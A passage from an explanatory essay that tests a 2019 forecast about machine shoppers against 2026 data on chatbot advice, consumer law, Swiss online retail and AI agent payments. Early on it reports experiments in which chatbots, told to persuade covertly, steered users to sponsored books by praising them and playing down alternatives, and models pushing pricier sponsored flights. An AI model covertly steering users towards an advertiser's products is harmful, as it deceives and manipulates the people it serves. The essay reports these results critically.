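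| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format made little difference, since the neutral chatbot did about as well as the search page. The large effect came from the instruction to persuade. Warnings and labels reduced it by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Meeting Frick's demand that people be able to recognise AI would not have helped either, because nobody had disguised the chatbot as a person.

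The chatbots used methods similar to those in the vacuum cleaner example. They rarely made outright false claims. They praised the sponsored books at length and described the others flatly or with caveats. Playing down the alternatives predicted a sponsored choice more strongly than praise did. Salvi and colleagues did not vary these techniques separately, so they can't be sure that the techniques caused the choices.

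They then offered each participant a dollar in place of the book. People whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as the rest, and most of those who kept it did not change their minds after learning about the sponsorship. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. But in every group more than 60% preferred the dollar, although the books cost 7.40 dollars on average. Most participants evidently did not care much which book they got, and it might be harder for a chatbot to sway someone spending their own money on a washing machine. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so steering readers towards them probably did little harm, whereas a real sponsor might pay most to promote products that shoppers would otherwise reject.

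*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when their instructions gently encouraged it. The paper also reports that users could largely avoid sponsored recommendations by briefly asking for a table. The most effective wording cut them by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table probably works because it shows the alternative and its price next to the sponsored option. It can't protect a household whose assistant orders without being asked, because nobody requests a table.

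### Legal protection and loyal agents

Mark Bartholomew, a law professor at the University at Buffalo, worries more about shopping agents that work well than about ones that fail. In *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, Bartholomew (2026) points out that companies advertise these tools for how well they sell. Mastercard, for example, reports that its shopping assistant turns 15% to 20% more browsers into buyers than ordinary search does. That figure alone doesn't show whether the assistant gives shoppers good advice or pressures them, since both lead to sales.

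He also thinks people would lose something even if the advice were good. They enjoy looking forward to a purchase, express their values by choosing fair-trade coffee, and show care by looking for a present. In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (2026), Bartholomew and his co-author Samuel Becher add that comparing goods teaches habits of judgement that people also need as citizens. The argument that people would lose something is persuasive for presents, but much less so for routine purchases such as washing powder.

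They argue that consumer law assumes a person deliberates at some point in a transaction. A rule that requires sellers to show buyers the interest rate or the sugar content does nothing if software does the buying. They propose standard labels showing which sources an agent consults and whether it favours affiliated sellers, with outside auditors to check them. They would also let people take their preferences and purchase history to a rival agent, and would require an off button for purchases with personal or political meaning. These laws would expire unless legislators renewed them, because the technology changes quickly.

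The book experiment gives reason to doubt that the labels would work, since most people in it followed the chatbot's advice despite a clear notice. The audits look more promising, because an auditor can compare thousands of recommendations and find a slant that no single buyer would see. Letting people move their data would weaken the feedback loop Frick describes by giving new companies data to start from. Wertenbroch points out that this kind of competition requires more companies to share personal data, which reduces privacy.

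Van Loo has the opposite complaint, that buyers get too little help from software. Businesses have repeatedly shut out tools that would have saved their customers money. AutoSlash, for instance, rebooked hire cars when the price fell, until leading rental companies cut off its access. Amazon has blocked other companies' shopping agents. Van Loo argues that American lawmakers in the 1930s strengthened unions for workers and stockbrokers for investors but created no comparable helper for consumers. He wants the law to give outside agents access to the data they need, and to hold some of them to a duty of loyalty.

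The two positions are mostly compatible. Bartholomew acknowledges that agents can compare prices and read the small print, and Van Loo recognises that commissions can bias them. Opening access without ensuring loyalty would let in more assistants like the one selling vacuum cleaners. But a loyal assistant that lacked access couldn't see the best offers, and the cost of getting around the barriers could push it towards commissions.

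According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), chatbots currently owe users no fiduciary duty and could put an advertiser first without the user's knowledge. Under a duty of loyalty, the operator would have to disclose the conflict, remove it or decline to serve. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) suggests that a general assistant advise the buyer while a separate, openly commercial agent sells for the merchant. Salvi and colleagues also suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims, which would address the cause of the steering rather than only disclose it, as a label does.

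Part of Bartholomew's objection would apply even to a perfectly loyal agent. Wertenbroch describes experiments in which people deliberately chose options they liked less after hearing that an algorithm could predict their choice. When they heard instead that the algorithm measured how well a choice matched their preferences, they tended to choose what they liked. Wertenbroch concludes that companies should present their algorithms in the second way. That may lead to better purchases, but it protects only the feeling of autonomy, and a company could use the same wording for an algorithm that steers customers.

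## How has the forecast fared by late 2026?

Frick made one of her checkable forecasts before the 2019 report, in a 2017 interview with the Swiss credit card company MyCard about the future of shopping. *How will we shop in 2030?*, vr-room.ch's summary of the interview, begins, "One in five purchases in Switzerland will soon be made online", and adds that Frick expects the trend to continue and shops to keep closing. The summary doesn't attribute the one-in-five figure to her, so the figure may come from MyCard or from the site itself.

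### Online sales and shop closures

Online shopping in Switzerland has not reached the forecast one-in-five share. Swiss online shops accounted for 12.5% of the country's retail sales by value in 2025, according to NIQ's *Onlinehandelsmarkt 2025* (2026). The market research company compiled the figures with the trade association HANDELSVERBAND.swiss and Swiss Post.

| Online share of Swiss retail sales | 2017 | 2021 | 2025 |
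|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 2.2% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Everything else | 13.7% | 18.1% | 19.7% |

Outside food, the online share of retail sales is almost one in five. But food makes up over 40% of retail sales, and people still buy nearly all of it in shops. The overall online share rose by about 0.6 percentage points in 2025. At that rate it would reach 20% in about 2038, later than a reader in 2017 would have understood by "soon".

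The answer depends a little on what counts as a purchase. The 12.5% excludes orders from foreign websites. Swiss shoppers spent 2.8 billion francs on these in 2025 and 13 billion at Swiss online shops, according to HANDELSVERBAND.swiss' *Schweizer Online-Konsum wächst im Jahr 2025 erneut um 6 Prozent* (2026). Including the foreign orders raises the share to about 15%. Adding travel and tickets, which many people book online, would raise it further. Counting purchases instead of francs would probably lower it, because people buy bread far more often than televisions.

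Home electronics come closest to repeating what happened to music. NIQ estimates that their online share rose from 36% in 2019 to 57% in 2025. Yet 41% of the electronics buyers in its survey bought mostly in shops, nearly as many as the 44% who bought mostly online.

Total sales in physical shops have held steady. Subtracting online sales from NIQ's totals leaves about 91 billion francs for physical shops in both 2024 and 2025, so online shops took most of the growth. Swiss retail sales rose slightly again in the first half of 2026, though parts of the non-food trade remained under pressure, according to Keystone-SDA's *Online retail is booming* (2026). The University of St.Gallen's *Trends in omni-channel retail 2026* (2026), a survey of just under 3,000 people in Switzerland, Germany and Austria, found that online and high-street shops remain equally important to Swiss consumers.

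Shops can still close while total sales hold steady, if the remaining ones sell more. In Germany, the retail federation HDE (2026) expects 4,900 more shops to close than open in 2026, after a net loss of 4,500 in 2025. It says the country has lost at least 4,500 a year for ten years. Frick predicted this pattern, but German figures are only indirect evidence about Switzerland. Algorithms also can't explain all the closures, since HDE describes the pandemic years as especially bitter.

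The Swiss figures give some support to the idea of data wealth. Thirteen of the 30 largest online shops for consumers are marketplaces, which can see what people search for and buy across many sellers. HANDELSVERBAND.swiss calls one of them, Digitec Galaxus, the big winner of 2025 and expects the marketplaces' dominance to grow. But marketplaces also offer a huge range of goods in one place, so we can't tell from their growth alone how much of it is due to data.

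GDI now sounds more relaxed about the future of shops. Its *Six reasons to be more confident about retail* advertises a September 2026 conference on how much of the retail crisis is real and how much is "simply a narrative". GDI's 2019 report contributed to that narrative.

### Amazon Go and the brain as a point of sale

In January 2026 Amazon announced that it was closing Amazon Go, the 2019 report's example of Silent Commerce, along with its Fresh supermarkets. *Amazon is closing its futuristic Go and Fresh stores* (Wahba, 2026) presents the closures as evidence that logistics and technology are not enough to make traditional retail work.

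The closures are weaker evidence about machine buyers, because customers at Amazon Go still walked to the shop, chose a sandwich and carried it out. The cameras and sensors only removed the till, so the shop was a weak example of machines doing the buying even in 2019. The technology will also remain in use after the shops close, according to Chain Drug Review's *Amazon to shutter all Go and Fresh stores*.

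Amazon's other plans fit less well with the idea that data makes shops unnecessary. Amazon knows more about its customers than most retailers do, yet it intends to add more than 100 Whole Foods supermarkets to the existing 550 or so over the next several years. It evidently expects people to want both shops and delivery, since it is also expanding same-day delivery of fresh food. That service now reaches about 2,300 American cities and towns, up from roughly 1,000 the summer before, and Chain Drug Review reports that its sales of perishable groceries have grown 40-fold since January 2025.

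The forecast that most people will have a wireless link between brain and computer is much further from coming true. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, first implanted its device in a person in January 2024. Small numbers of people have received such implants, mostly in trials. Most of them have severe paralysis, and they use the implants to move a cursor or produce text or speech.

These devices mainly read signals from the brain. To sell someone a synthetic memory, a company would have to write it into the brain, and no device can do that. Healthy shoppers would also need a reason to accept an implant when a phone already lets them order almost anything in a few seconds. Bosshart and colleagues were looking at least three decades ahead, so the forecast could still come true, but the medical trials are weak evidence that it will.

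### Finding products with AI

Many reports of an AI shopping boom count people who ask a chatbot what to buy and then buy it themselves. In these cases the chatbot only recommends, which is the first stage of delegation.

This kind of use is growing fast. On Cyber Monday 2026, American shopping sites received 91% more visits from AI services than a year earlier, and nearly 15 times as many as in 2024, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Adobe, which sells analytics software to retailers, counts a visit when a person clicks a link. Visits from AI services were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase, up from 17% in 2025.

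The rise could mean chatbots have become better at matching people with products. It could also reflect who uses them, since someone who asks a chatbot to compare three televisions is probably closer to buying one than someone who taps an advertisement on social media. Adobe's comparison can't separate the two explanations.

The growth also starts from a low base. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites an analysis of Similarweb's web-traffic data by the consultancy Bain, which found that AI assistants account for less than 1% of visits to retailers' sites. That figure excludes people who ask a chatbot for advice and then visit the shop or its site directly, as well as those who use retailers' own assistants. Kearney, another consultancy, credits Amazon's assistant with supporting $12 billion of additional sales in 2025, about 2% of the company's business.

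Wahba also reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. The effect is smaller in Switzerland, where the St. Gallen researchers found that AI still had a limited influence on shopping in spring 2026.

### Letting AI pay

According to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), OpenAI soon moved away from Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users buy from Etsy in autumn 2025, and by March 2026 had introduced a redesigned way to find and compare products. In effect, it went back from the third stage of delegation to the first.

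OpenAI tried again in November 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details. The user must approve every purchase and pass a security check. At first, only American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro can use it, a small fraction of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week.

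The wallet therefore belongs to the third stage, ordering after approval. Letting agents buy within set limits on spending, product category or time would be the fourth stage, and OpenAI expects users to do this eventually, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) uses a large set of data from online shops that use Forter's fraud protection, and counts only orders that an agent completed, including the payment. In the week before Cyber Monday, Meta's agent, Muse, released in September 2026, placed 53% of these orders, xAI's Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, agents placed orders at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season.

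That multiple doesn't show how common agents' orders are, because Forter gives it without their share of all orders. A rise from 10 orders to 1,970 would produce the same multiple. Figures from the payment company Stripe give a better idea of the scale. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, cites a *New York Times* report that Stripe recorded 20 million dollars in agents' orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe's total payments over the same days in 2025 were 40 billion dollars, so agents' orders equalled 0.05% of that total.

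Stripe sees only part of the market and may not recognise every agent, but people still did almost all the buying. Even if Stripe recorded only a tenth of what agents spent, the full amount would be 200 million dollars, about 0.4% of the 48.6 billion that Adobe counted in American online spending from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday.

Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, told the newspaper that this was "a three-month-old technology" and that people who tried it seemed to come back. Stripe and Forter both sell services for agent payments and would gain from a boom, so Stripe's small total is more believable than a large one would have been.

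The kinds of things agents bought are more surprising than how little they bought. The examples of hot chocolate in the 2019 report and detergent in Gal and Elkin-Koren's work suggest that machines would start with small, dull purchases. On Forter's network, the average agent order was worth 218 dollars during the 2026 peak season, against 98 dollars when people bought directly. Travel orders averaged 509 dollars over the autumn. A few expensive orders pull these averages up, and 72% of agent orders cost less than 200 dollars. Even so, early users seem at least as willing to delegate purchases that take effort to research, such as a trip, as purchases that bore them. An agent that needs approval for each order also saves little time on routine purchases such as washing powder.

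In the last week of November, the agents placed 80% of their orders through shops' ordinary web pages, adding goods to the basket and filling in forms as a person would. Only 20% went through a protocol designed for machines. In early September, before Muse arrived, the proportions were almost the reverse. In her 2017 interview, Frick expected virtual worlds to replace traditional websites, but for now even the agents need those websites. Nothing like the silent auction among cafés has yet become normal.

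Agents also still make a lot of mistakes. In autumn 2026 Visa asked 22 of them to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips for each agent. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. In Visa's test, agents had to find out what the shopper needed, a difficulty that the mock-shop experiments by Allouah and colleagues left out.

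Muse is free, and Landymore reports that Meta hopes to cover its running costs with transaction fees from the agents' online checkouts. If those fees vary between sellers or rise with the price, Meta will have the same incentive as the operator of the vacuum cleaner assistant.

### Distrust and convenience

GDI's later research helps to explain who might want a machine to shop for them. *Fed up of traipsing around in Germany* (2024) presents results from GDI's study *Going Shopping is Dead*. In Switzerland, 29% of people said they had come to enjoy shopping less over the previous five years, and 19% said they enjoyed it more. In Germany the figures were 41% and 14%. About a quarter of the Swiss and a third of the Germans would prefer to spend no time on shopping at all, and the Swiss ranked it below paid work. These are large minorities, but the study's title overstates the results, because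 most people did not say that they had stopped enjoying shopping.

Many people distrust the companies that would provide software to shop for them, even though such software seems an obvious fit for anyone who would rather not shop at all. For *Smart and Human* (GDI, 2025), Gianluca Scheidegger and Johannes Bauer surveyed about 300 retail managers in Germany and Switzerland as well as the 3,000 consumers. In *AI in retail* (GDI, 2025), an interview with the two researchers, Scheidegger says that about 75% of consumers fear misuse of AI and almost as many fear manipulation through false information. Only 5% believe that customers will really benefit in the end.

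Managers' assessments largely matched these fears, according to Bauer. Many companies mainly want to cut costs, and they invest heavily in personalised advertising, which most people find annoying even when it suits them. This is a problem for the 2019 report's idea of data wealth, because a company can be very good at making money from data and still use it for things its customers would rather do without.

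The distrust is compatible with Frick's claim that convenience wins. Scheidegger points out that many people use personalised recommendations, chatbots and automatic translation without thinking of them as AI, so some of the people who told GDI they feared AI were probably already using it. Almost half of the respondents saw less human contact as an advantage of AI, yet 40% said they would boycott shops without staff. People can also believe that companies will gain the most from AI and still use it because it saves them time.

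The tiny volume of agent orders doesn't show that distrust is holding people back either. An agent that gets four trips in ten wrong and asks for approval each time isn't very convenient yet, and most people outside the United States can't use ChatGPT's wallet. Uptake of such a service would be slow whether Frick's claim is right or distrust decides the matter.

Frick's claim about convenience is hard to test because either outcome can be made to fit it. If people adopt machine buyers, that supports the claim, and if they don't, the machines can be called not convenient enough. A fairer test would need a reliable agent that anyone could use for routine goods, and a measure of effort that doesn't depend on whether people adopt the agent. Frick would have a strong case if people who distrust AI companies then used it about as much as everyone else, but not if they avoided it even though it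 saved them time and money.

Swiss grocery shopping offers a rough version of this test without AI. Home delivery saves a trip and requires little trust, yet the online share of food sales fell from 3.8% in 2021 to 3.0% in 2025. The pandemic had pushed up the 2021 figure, and delivery costs money. Convenience could still explain why people shop in person, since many may find it easier to buy bread on the way home than to wait for a van.
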